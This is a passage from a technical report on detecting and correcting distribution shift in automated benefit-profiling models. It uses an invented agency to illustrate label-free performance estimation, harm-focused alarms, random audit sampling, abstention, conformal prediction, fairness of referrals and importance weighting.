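They put the usual error of the thresholded estimate at 0.4 to 5.8 points, although it was 7.1 on a collection of online comments. The estimates were much worse when the new data contained subtypes, such as a breed of dog, that were absent from training. An agency would most need a reliable estimate in that situation. With an estimate that is off by 3 points, the agency could not distinguish its original error of 6.5% from the 8% under the new rule. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) reports that the method worked well on two standard image collections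 but less well, for some networks, on bird species and three-dimensional scenes.

For profiling, an agency also needs to know the share of flags that are correct, which confidence scores can misestimate even when they get the overall accuracy right. Suppose a model leaves 900 of 1,000 applications unflagged with an average confidence of 96%, but only 94% of those decisions are right. It flags the other 100 with an average confidence of 60%, but 78% of those flags are right. The average confidence over all 1,000 is 92.4%, which matches the true accuracy, but the estimated share of correct flags is 18 points too low. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this problem with MOVAL, a tool that adjusts the confidence separately for each class. They report that it reduced estimation errors by 43% in real-world classification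 tasks and can also estimate measures such as precision and recall. They tested their own tool and used image data, so an agency cannot assume the same gain for its forms.

All of these estimates fail under some concept shifts. For the invented agency, suppose the estimate is perfect as long as each group's error rate stays the same:

| Situation | Stability index | Estimated error | True error |
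|---|---|---|---|
| As at training | 0 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| New mix of applicants | 0.54 | 11% | 11% |
| New rules with the old mix | 0 | 6.5% | 8% |
| New mix and new rules | 0.54 | 11% | 17% |

The expenses rule changes neither the forms nor the model's confidence, so no calculation based on them can detect it. In the last row, the agency would get an alarm and a plausible explanation for it but still underestimate the error by 6 points.

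Garg and colleagues proved that estimates of accuracy, like guarantees, always need an assumption about the type of shift. In an example with different invented figures, 10% of past applicants were self-employed. Mistakes occurred in 46% of their applications and 6% of those from employees, or 10% of all applications, so a model that never flags anyone had an error of 10%. Now 26% of applicants are self-employed. Under covariate shift, the mistake rate in each group is unchanged, and the error is 0.26 × 46% + 0.74 × 6%, or about 16%. Under label shift, mistakes have become more common, but the self-employed still submit 46% of the faulty applications and 6% of the correct ones. Their share of all applicants can then reach 26% only if half of all applications are faulty, so the error is 50%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which error is correct.

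*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume covariate shift. An agency should therefore state that assumption next to every estimated error and ask its legal department and caseworkers each month whether anything has happened that would make it false.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

Many changes in the inputs do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and evaluated it on the same objects photographed from the other. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier remained just as accurate. The tests even detected a difference between the standard training and test images in a well-known collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in one part leaned slightly more to the right.

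As a remedy, they suggest training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. People then label the cases that the classifier is most confident are new, and compare those labels with the deployed model's predictions. If the model does badly on these cases, the change is probably harmful. The invented agency could have caseworkers fully check the 50 applications that least resemble the old ones. The error on these 50 would not be an estimate of the overall error, because they were chosen for being unusual. The check would also miss the effect of the expenses rule, because the applications it affects look just like the old ones.

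*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews newer methods that aim to raise an alarm only when performance suffers. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate where the first one is wrong, and monitor the estimated errors instead of the inputs. Prinster and colleagues (2025) use a sequential test that adapts to mild covariate shift, so it does not raise an alarm when only the mix of cases changes slightly. When it does raise one, it helps to distinguish concept shift from extreme covariate shift. The review criticizes these methods for not being connected to any procedure for assessing and responding to an alarm. An agency has to decide beforehand who investigates and who may switch the model off.

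Methods that use no outcomes also depend on assumptions about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, consider these assumptions difficult to check and use a small number of true outcomes instead. They build on a sequential method that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. It raises an alarm at time $t$ when

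$$L_t>U_0+\epsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $U_0$ is an upper bound on the error before release, $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average error since release, and $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerated increase. The bounds allow for sampling error at all times together, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

The invented agency measured an error of 6.5% on 2,000 held-out cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/0.05)/(2\times 2000)}$, or 2.7 points, for an upper bound of 9.2%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds only once the agency is confident that the average error exceeds 14.2%. If the average error rose to 11% and stayed there, it would never reach that threshold. A tighter formula or a larger test set before release would lower the threshold.

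Averaging over the whole period also delays the alarm. If the error stays at 6.5% for two years and then jumps to 17%, the average does not pass 11.5% for another 22 months, even if the agency knows every outcome. Zhang and colleagues chose the average to detect lasting deterioration, and they point to other methods that test the current error. An agency whose rules change on known dates should start a new average on each date.

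Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of outcomes needed by using a second model to guess the missing ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat\varepsilon=\tilde e_{\text{unchecked}}+\big(e_{\text{checked}}-\tilde e_{\text{checked}}\big),$$

where $e$ is the error according to true outcomes and $\tilde e$ the error according to the second model's guesses. Suppose the guesses imply an error of 9% on 5,000 unchecked applications and 10% on 300 checked ones, while the full checks show that the true error on those 300 was 14%. The estimate is 9 + (14 − 10) = 13%. A poor second model does not bias the result, because the checked cases correct for its mistakes. It only makes the estimate less precise, and the full method then gives the guesses less weight.

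In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to images and supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a version using only true labels did so at about step 800. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the first two methods raised the alarm at about steps 500 and 530. Using guesses for the unlabelled cases therefore reduced the number of labelled cases needed after the error passed the limit by 12% to 20%. Most of these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many agencies would accept, and a stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen the delay.

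### When only some outcomes are known

The labelled cases in these methods must be a random sample of current cases, but organisations rarely get such a sample from their ordinary work. They usually get selective labels, which distorted Amsterdam's training data and also distort monitoring, in ways that vary by field. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never find out whether it was genuine, and a welfare office finds mistakes only in the applications it checks.

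Suppose the invented agency's model flags 650 of 10,000 applications, and full checks find a mistake in 350 of them. Another 350 applications contain mistakes but aren't flagged. The model is therefore wrong about 650 applications, 300 flagged incorrectly and 350 missed, which gives the 6.5% error rate. The new expenses rule then leads to 150 more mistakes, all in unflagged applications from self-employed people, and the error rate rises to 8%. The share of all mistakes that the model catches falls from 50% to 41%. The agency can't see this change in its results because it checks only flagged applications, and 54% of those flags are still correct.

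The remedy, as in the silent run, is to check a random sample as well, this time of the unflagged applications. If the agency checks 500 of the 9,350, it will find about 19 mistakes before the rule change and 27 after it. Each checked case stands for 18.7 unflagged ones, so 27 mistakes suggest about 505 in total, close to the true 500. In general, an analyst can weight each checked case by the inverse of its probability $\pi_i$ of being selected:

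$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\frac{\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\neq y_i]}{\pi_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of applications. This lets the agency check some groups more often than others without biasing the overall estimate, but only if every application has some chance of selection.

A difference between 19 and 27 could still be due to chance. The agency can learn more by looking at the self-employed people in the sample. If 150 of the 1,000 self-employed applicants have a flag, a sample of 500 unflagged applications includes about 45 self-employed people. If 100 of the 350 unnoticed mistakes before the rule change involved self-employed applicants, the agency should find about 5 mistakes among those 45 people before the change and about 13 after it.

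These checks burden the people selected. Of the 500 applicants, 473 have done nothing wrong and gave the agency no reason to suspect them. They may have to find old bank statements, explain their living arrangements, and manage without the money if payment stops during the check. The agency can reduce the burden by paying first and checking afterwards, using records it already holds, and not selecting the same person twice in a year. It should also tell people that a computer drew their names at random, since a letter announcing an investigation suggests suspicion. Checking only self-employed people would detect the effect of the expenses rule with fewer checks, but it would place the whole burden on one group and miss changes elsewhere.

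In credit and fraud detection, outcomes are missing for people whom the model rejected, so collecting a random sample means overruling some rejections. If a lender accepts 200 applicants whom it would normally refuse, and 30% of them default, it loses money on 60 loans and leaves those borrowers with debts they cannot repay. Keeping these loans small limits the damage. Accepting only applicants just below the cut-off costs less, but the lender then learns nothing about people with much lower scores. A bank that lets through a few randomly chosen suspicious payments should bear the losses itself, because the account holders did not agree to the experiment.

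The caseworkers who check applications should not know which ones the model flagged. If they search harder when they see a flag, they will find more mistakes in flagged applications and miss some in the random sample, which will make the model seem more accurate than it is.

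## Withholding automatic decisions on unfamiliar cases

Monitoring compares whole groups of applications, but an agency also has to decide what to do with each one. When the first applicant who lives on income from delivery apps submits a form to the invented agency, no alarm will sound, and the model will produce a score as usual. The agency can instead let the system abstain, which means that it declines to decide the case and passes it to a person. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, write the rule for a model $h$ as

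$$\text{decision}(x)=\begin{cases}h(x) & \text{if } v(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v(x)$ scores how far one can rely on the prediction for case $x$, and $\tau$ is a threshold.

### Scoring a single case

The easiest score to obtain is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the most likely outcome. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) separates two possible causes of low confidence: too few similar past cases, or plenty of similar cases with mixed outcomes. If 50 of 100 people with identical records had the outcome, the true rate is probably close to 50%, and more data would only confirm this. Neither "yes" nor "no" is then a defensible prediction for the group.

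If $K$ of $N$ similar people had the outcome, and every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate of the rate is $(K+1)/(N+2)$. This estimate depends on the number of cases even when the observed rate is the same. If nobody had the outcome, the estimate is 20% for three people and about 1% for a hundred.

Distance from the training data is a more direct measure of unfamiliarity. An analyst can put all fields on a common scale and average the distances from a new record to the ten most similar training records. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far a record is from the average training record, allowing for how much the fields vary and how they are correlated.

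A developer can also train several models on the same data, with different random settings, and see whether they agree. If five models estimate the risk of a mistake at 10%, 15%, 40%, 70% and 85%, the average is 44%, but the spread shows that the past cases don't determine the answer. If all five give 44%, the case is more likely to be ambiguous than unfamiliar. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation because it trains only one network and runs it many times with random parts switched off. Agreement is weak evidence if the models share a shortcut, since five models that all rely on the office code will agree even when it leads them to the wrong answer.

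### How many cases to refer

To decide 90% of cases automatically, the agency sets the threshold $\tau$ so that 10% of held-out past cases score below it. Suppose that, out of 10,000 applications, the model misjudges 29% of the 1,000 it is least confident about, 12% of the next 1,000 and 3% of the other 8,000, which gives its usual overall error rate of 6.5%. Suppose also that caseworkers misjudge 10% of the applications they receive.

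| Applications referred, of 10,000 | Error rate of automatic decisions | Mistakes by the model | Mistakes by caseworkers | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% | 650 | 0 | 650 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 360 | 100 | 460 |
| 2,000 | 3% | 240 | 200 | 440 |

Referring the second thousand applications lowers the model's error rate by a quarter but reduces the total number of mistakes by only 20. If caseworkers misjudged 15% of these applications, referring them would increase the total by 30. An agency therefore needs to measure its caseworkers' accuracy on the referred cases before it chooses a threshold.

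### Why a model can be confident about something new

A classifier learns a boundary between outcomes, and its confidence usually depends on how far a case lies from that boundary. A case can be far from the boundary and also far from all the training data. Suppose a simple model sets the log-odds of a mistake at the number of income sources minus two, and no past applicant had more than four sources. The predicted probability of a mistake is 88% for an applicant with four sources and 99.995% for a delivery worker with twelve, although no past case supports the second figure. Many neural networks behave the same way because they also extrapolate linearly far from their training data.

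Pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN can fail differently. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, describe them with a simplified formula:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\alpha\pi_y+\sum_i\beta(d_i)\,\mathbf 1[y_i=y]}{\alpha+\sum_i\beta(d_i)}.$$

$d_i$ is the distance from the new case to past case $i$, and the weight $\beta$ shrinks towards zero as that distance grows. When the new case is far from all past cases, the model's probability for outcome $y$ reduces to $\pi_y$, the share of that outcome the model assumes at the start. If the assumed shares are equal, confidence falls to its minimum, as it should. But if the model assumes that 93% of applications are correct, it will be 93% confident that a completely unfamiliar application is correct, and a confidence threshold of 90% would allow an automatic decision.

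### Tests of out-of-distribution detection

Researchers call the task of recognising such cases out-of-distribution detection. Wu and colleagues tested it on 14 tables of data. They removed one class of outcome from the past cases and measured how well each method distinguished records of that class from records of known classes. All the test records came from people, courses, periods or other sources that were absent from the past cases. The table shows the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

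| Method | New sources, average | New sources, worst table | Familiar sources, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN's confidence | 0.566 | 0.131 | 0.676 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.712 | 0.465 | 0.738 |
| Distance to nearest records | 0.742 | 0.485 | 0.786 |
| TabPFN's unsupervised outlier score | 0.749 | 0.341 | not reported |
| CCD, the new method | 0.818 | 0.488 | 0.865 |

Confidence was barely better than guessing, and on some tables much worse, because the model was more confident about the unknown class than about the known ones. The last column shows the results when the known-class test records come from the same sources as the past cases, as in an ordinary random split. Every method with a figure in that column looks better there than it would in use.

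A confidence threshold can withhold the wrong decisions, because new people look unfamiliar to a model even when nothing important about them has changed. On a table of gesture recordings, TabPFN's median confidence was 98% for known classes from familiar sources, 51% for the same classes from new sources, and 76% for a class it had never seen. A threshold of 70% would have rejected most records of known classes from new sources and accepted most records of the unseen class.

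CCD deals with this by leaving out one set of sources at a time and scoring its records against the rest. These scores show how unfamiliar records from an ordinary new source look, and CCD judges test records against that standard. The invented agency could do the same with its district offices. The evidence for CCD comes from its own developers, and its lead over TabPFN's outlier score could be due to chance (p = 0.17). On its worst table it did no better than guessing. Because its results vary this much, CCD needs testing on more tables. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,446 data sets for the related task of finding outliers, compared with 57 in the usual benchmark.

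In profiling, the outcome often has only two values, so an unfamiliar case is usually a new kind of person rather than a new kind of outcome. Tamang and colleagues argue that a model should both cope with changed inputs and reject what it cannot classify. A distance score alone cannot separate the cases a model can handle from those it should reject, because it measures only how unusual a record is. For example, an applicant with a rare occupation may have an unusual record but still be easy to judge if the form is simple. A distance score will also miss the effect of the new expenses rule, as comparisons of inputs do.

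### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It suits a model with several outcomes, so suppose the agency has a second model that predicts whether a check would find no mistake, a wrong income, a wrong household or a missing document. The split version, as Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, describe it, requires only some past cases that nobody used for training. For a target of 90%, or $\alpha=0.1$, the agency:

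1. sets aside $n=999$ such cases with known outcomes, the calibration cases;
2. gives each a score for how badly the model did, for example $s_i=1-\hat p(y_i\mid x_i)$, one minus the probability that the model gave the true outcome;
3. sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one with rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=900$ as the cut-off $\hat q$, say 0.80;
4. includes in the set for a new application every outcome with a score of at most 0.80, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 20%.

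If the model gives an application a 90% probability of having no mistake, the set contains only that outcome, and the system decides the application automatically. If the model gives 55% to no mistake and 30% to a wrong income, the set contains both outcomes, and a caseworker decides instead.

The guarantee is

$$\Pr[y\in C(x)]\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(x)$ is the set. It holds for any model, however poor, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. A poor model pays for the guarantee with larger sets.

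Coverage, the share of sets that contain the true outcome, can be high even when many automatic decisions are wrong, so the agency has to measure that error separately. Suppose half of all applications get large sets that always contain the truth, and the other half get a single outcome that is right 80% of the time. Coverage is 90%, but one in five automatic decisions is wrong.

### When the mix of applicants changes

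Suppose the sets contain the true outcome for 92% of employees and 72% of the self-employed. With the old and new mix of applicants, coverage is

$$0.9\times 92\%+0.1\times 72\%=90\%,\qquad 0.6\times 92\%+0.4\times 72\%=84\%.$$

Nothing has changed within either group, but the new applicants are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the guarantee no longer applies. Even before the change, it did not ensure 90% coverage for self-employed applicants specifically. For every 10,000 applications, the number of self-employed applicants whose prediction set omits the true outcome rises from 280 to 1,120.

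Real losses of coverage can be far larger. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on later data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell short of the 90% target by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points, although all eight tasks went through the same period. Standard tests detected a shift in every task but gave almost no indication of which would fail. Losses were generally larger where a model relied heavily on one field, but there were exceptions, including a model that took 43% of its information from one field and lost almost no coverage.

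### Weighted and adaptive versions

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new population. Each case gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

and the analyst chooses the cut-off so that the cases below it carry 90% of the total weight. For the invented agency, a self-employed case counts 0.4/0.1 = 4 times and an employee's case 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67 times. The cut-off rises, and coverage might become 95% for employees and 82.5% for the self-employed, which averages 90% with the new mix. The self-employed still get less than 90%. The cut-off is also less certain, because the 999 weighted cases carry about as much information as 500 unweighted ones.

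*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) states that the method requires a covariate shift and known weights, though in practice someone has to estimate the weights. Every kind of new applicant must also appear among the calibration cases, because weighting cannot account for delivery workers if those cases include none. If the expenses rule changes while the mix of applicants stays the same, all the weights equal 1 and the method has no effect.

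When the shift does not fit such a description, there is still a general bound on the loss of coverage. As Lee recounts, Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 that this loss depends on how much the distribution of scores has changed. If only the mix changes, the agency's old and new populations overlap by at least 70%, so coverage can fall by at most 30 points, from 90% to 60%. It actually fell only to 84%, so the bound would have been of little use to the agency.

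*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) describes a way to recalibrate on new cases whose outcomes are unknown, using labels derived from the model's own predictions. On three image collections, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. The guarantee assumes a limit on how far the inputs typical of each outcome can shift.

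Adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès in 2021, makes no assumption about the type of shift. It adjusts the permitted error after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed. With a 90% target and $\gamma=0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the long-run error settles at 10%. After 1,000 cases, the average error is certain to be within about 9 points of the target, and after 10,000 within about 1 point.

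This guarantee holds even when the expenses rule changes, but only if the outcome of every case arrives in time for the next adjustment. An agency that fully checks a few hundred applications a year, months after they come in, cannot meet that condition. It could adjust after each randomly checked case, but would then need years to get close to the target. The guarantee also applies to an average over time, so a system can meet it by giving some applicants sets that contain every outcome. Lee found that the method restored average coverage after the pandemic shift, but the sets became much less informative.

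| Method | Assumption | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Old and new cases are exchangeable | Any shift; individuals and groups |
| Weighted | Only the inputs change, and the weights are known | Changes in rules; individuals and groups |
| Adaptive | Each outcome arrives before the next adjustment | Any particular period; individuals and groups |
| Separate calibration for each group | Cases within each group are exchangeable | Changes within a group; individuals |

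### Guarantees for groups and individuals

Cresswell and colleagues point out that the guarantee an applicant would like, one for people exactly like them, is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. The agency can instead calibrate each group separately, which is known as Mondrian conformal prediction. If it does this for employees and the self-employed, both groups get 90% coverage, even if their shares of the applicants change. But about 100 of the agency's 999 calibration cases come from the self-employed, so the coverage the self-employed actually receive could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

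Prediction sets can have equal coverage across groups and still help people more with some groups than with others. Cresswell and colleagues recruited 600 people to recognise occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, and emotions from voices. Some worked unaided, and others saw prediction sets. Calibrating the sets separately for each group brought the groups' coverage closer together by enlarging the sets for groups that were harder to classify. Larger sets help people less, so the benefit was more unequal than with ordinary sets in all three tasks. For photographs, the separately calibrated sets improved the odds of a correct answer 1.51 times as much for the age group where they helped most as for the one where they helped least, compared with 1.26 times for ordinary sets.

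They recommend equalising the size of the sets instead. Their participants were paid volunteers, not trained caseworkers. Several results for single groups were not statistically significant, although the direction was the same in all three tasks. At the invented agency, a larger set means a referral, so separate calibration would protect the self-employed from wrong automatic decisions but make more of them wait.

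### Who gains accuracy from abstention

Withholding uncertain predictions usually raises average accuracy, but the gain can go mostly to people for whom the model already worked well. Jones and colleagues showed this on five image and text datasets where models rely on shortcuts. On pairs of sentences, withholding the least confident half of the predictions raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On portraits, withholding more predictions lowered accuracy in the worst group.

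Withholding uncertain predictions can lower accuracy because a model that relies on a shortcut is often confidently wrong. Suppose a model is right about 60 of 100 people in a group and wrong about 40, and that 30 of the right predictions but only 10 of the wrong ones are uncertain. Withholding the uncertain predictions leaves 30 right and 30 wrong, so accuracy drops from 60% to 50%. One of the collections contained chest X-rays, in which a chest tube is a sign that doctors have already found and treated fluid around the lung. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients whose illness nobody has noticed yet. Jones and colleagues found that withholding uncertain predictions improved accuracy in every group when they trained the models with group robust optimisation.

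Lenders and colleagues found a similar effect in census data on income, which is closer to profiling. When a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, withheld its least confident 20% of predictions, accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. The share of high earners wrongly predicted to have a low income fell for white men but rose for the other groups, and the gap between white men and Black women reached 40 percentage points. Their method also withholds predictions that look discriminatory compared with the outcomes of similar people. It halved the largest gap to about 20 points, with 80% accuracy.

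### Who gets referred

A confidence threshold tends to refer members of small groups more often, because the model was trained on fewer people like them. In a well-known set of American census records, O'Neill and Costello divided people into cells with identical entries in every field. They found that 37% of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. Their classifier supplements the evidence for small cells with evidence from the larger groups they belong to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out both answers.

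A model can refer different groups at similar rates. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on models that predict pupils' answers to mathematics questions and abstain on about 20% of them. The rate was 19% to 22% for every gender, but 15% to 18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% in years 9 to 11. The paper does not treat the difference by age as unfair, because older pupils get harder questions. An agency could use the same reasoning to justify referring more self-employed applicants, whose forms are harder to judge. But while a pupil loses nothing when a model abstains, an applicant may wait weeks for money.

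*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines the legal risk of abstention in the United Kingdom. Abstention creates two tracks, a quick and consistent one for people similar to those in the training data and a slower one that depends on the individual reviewer. If members of a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, are sent to review more often, a neutral threshold may amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. The organisation would then have to show that abstention is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. That is difficult if better calibration or separate thresholds for groups would do less harm, or if reviewers make at least as many mistakes as the model.

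### What reviewers do with the cases

Referrals can grow quickly when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the invented agency's threshold refers 5% of employees and 55% of the self-employed. With the old mix, that is 1,000 of 10,000 applications. With the new mix it is 2,500, including 2,200 from the self-employed. If the agency has 500 hours of staff time for reviews, the time for each falls from 30 minutes to 12. Lowering the threshold to keep referrals at 1,000 would stop the caseworkers' workload from rising, but the system would then decide 1,500 applications that the agency had considered too uncertain for it.

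Sargeant and colleagues also question whether reviewers correct the model. People often accept a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, and explanations can make them more likely to accept it whether or not it is right. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and colleagues in which most of the reviewers' overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already better off. A reviewer who only confirms the score also does little to fulfil an applicant's legal right to human intervention.

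A proposed alternative to abstention is to show the reviewer every prediction, with a warning on uncertain ones. Its proponents consider this easier to defend in law because it puts everyone through the same process and discards no information. They do not claim that it leads to better decisions. Warnings may have little effect. Critics raised this objection to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling that judges could use a reoffending score if it came with five written cautions. A warning may also lead a prejudiced reviewer to overrule a prediction that favoured the applicant.

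Whether to show the reviewer the model's score should depend on why the prediction is uncertain. If many similar people had mixed outcomes, a score near 50% accurately reflects those outcomes, and hiding it loses information. If the training data included nobody like the applicant, the score has little evidence behind it and can only mislead. The choice should also depend on what the reviewer can find out. A loan officer has no more information than the model about whether someone will repay in three years, while a caseworker can resolve the uncertainty by asking for a bank statement.

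The invented agency should therefore hide the score for applicants who are very different from all its past cases, give caseworkers enough time to examine the documents, and pay benefits provisionally if the review takes long. It should also record how often each group is referred, how long its members wait and how many reviews turn out to be wrong. If most referrals still come from the self-employed, the agency needs to correct the model, because reviewing cases one by one doesn't fix its known weakness with that group.

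## Correcting and retraining a model after its inputs change

The right correction depends on which factor of the distribution changed and whether the agency knows any outcomes for new cases. *CausalShift* (2026), a preprint proposing software to make this choice, notes that existing tests can detect covariate shift but don't show how to correct it. It proposes reweighting for covariate shift and retraining for concept shift. In the preprint's own tests with mild shifts, the software did no better than ordinary training, so leaving a model alone is sometimes reasonable.

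| What changed at the invented agency | What the agency has | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants | Old cases with outcomes, new applications without | Weight the old cases and retrain |
| How common mistakes are | The model's error rates on old cases, new predictions | Correct the predicted odds |
| The meaning of a score, in the same way for a whole group | A few hundred new outcomes | Recalibrate the scores |
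| Which applications contain a mistake | Many new outcomes, or old cases judged again under the new rule | Retrain |
| A new kind of applicant appeared | No comparable cases | Refer these applicants and collect outcomes |
| Nobody knows yet | An alarm | Suspend the model where it does harm |

### Suspending the model

Finding the cause of an alarm and preparing a correction can take months, and the invented agency must decide what to do in the meantime. With the new mix of applicants and the new expenses rule, its model misjudges 1,400 of 4,000 self-employed applicants, or 35%. If caseworkers misjudge 10% of these applications, suspending the model for this group prevents about 1,000 mistakes. The model still misjudges only 5% of employees, so there is no reason to suspend it for them.

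During a suspension, caseworkers would need 2,000 hours to review 4,000 applications at 30 minutes each. If the agency has only 500 hours of staff time, they can review 1,000, and the agency could pay the other 3,000 applicants and later check a random sample of their applications. Going back to an earlier version of the model would not help, because the developers trained that version under the old rule too. Rolling back is useful when an update caused the fault.

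The agency can keep running the suspended model and store its scores without using them in decisions. When outcomes arrive, staff can compare them with the stored scores to see whether a correction would have worked.

### Covariate shift: weighting the old cases

When only the mix of inputs has changed, the old cases still show the right relation between inputs and outcomes but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the method to Shimodaira, who published it in 2000. The expected loss in deployment is

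$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\sum_{x,y}Q(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(x,y)=\mathbb E_P[w(x)\,\ell],$$

with $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$. The first step assumes covariate shift, since it uses the old relation $P(y\mid x)$ for the new population. The second only multiplies and divides by $P(x)$. Developers can therefore estimate the loss on new applicants from old cases, by giving each case the weight $w(x)$, and train the model to minimise it.

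For the invented agency, the weights are the same as in weighted conformal prediction, about 0.67 for an employee and 4 for a self-employed applicant. In practice, they can be estimated with a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of each, the weight is $w=\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the classifier's probability that a record is new.

The weights can change which model training selects. Of the two models compared in the section on training, ordinary training selects model A, which does better on employees, while weighted training selects model B, which does better on the self-employed and has the lower error with the new mix. Weighting makes little difference if a flexible model and plenty of data make it possible to predict well for both groups, because the best prediction for each record is the same in both populations.

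Weighting also makes the data less informative. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If the agency has 10,000 training cases, 9,000 from employees and 1,000 from the self-employed, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to 20,000. The effective sample size is 5,000, so the agency has lost half its information.

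The loss can be much worse when a group was rare in the old data. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 old cases came from farmers, who now make up 5% of applicants. Each farmer gets a weight of 50, and if a caseworker recorded one of those outcomes wrongly, the error counts as much as 50 ordinary ones. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a model can become overly sensitive to a few cases, or even to one. It also warns that theoretical guarantees for weighting require the average squared weight to be finite, a condition that real data often violate. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) adds that much existing work assumes the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly.

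The change in employment status halves the effective sample size. If changes in ten independent fields each halved it, 10,000 cases would carry about as much information as ten. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting features before weighting. An agency should leave out fields that have changed but don't help predict mistakes, such as the browser an applicant used.

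Developers can also soften the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the agency's weights become 0.82 and 2, and the effective sample size rises to about 8,700. But the self-employed then count as only 21% of applicants instead of 40%, and training selects model A again. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things developers do not know, including the size of the shift and the accuracy of their estimated weights. The paper averages models with different degrees of correction instead of relying on one.

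Reweighting cannot help with applicants who have no counterpart in the training data, such as delivery workers, because the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ is undefined where $P(x)=0$. The average weight can reveal this gap. It should be close to 1, but if 10% of new applicants are of a kind absent from the old data, the correct weights average only 0.9. Rescaling the weights to average 1, as some software does, hides the shortfall. The effective sample size does not reveal the gap because it describes only the old cases.

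### Label shift: correcting the predicted odds

When mistakes become more or less common but faulty and correct applications each look the same as before, the agency can correct its scores without retraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a mistake in the old population are

$$\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid 1)}{P(x\mid 0)}\cdot\frac{P(1)}{P(0)},$$

where 1 stands for a mistake and 0 for none. The same equation holds for $Q$, and under label shift the first factor on the right is identical in both. Dividing one equation by the other gives

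$$\frac{Q(1\mid x)}{Q(0\mid x)}=\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}\cdot\frac{Q(1)/Q(0)}{P(1)/P(0)}.$$

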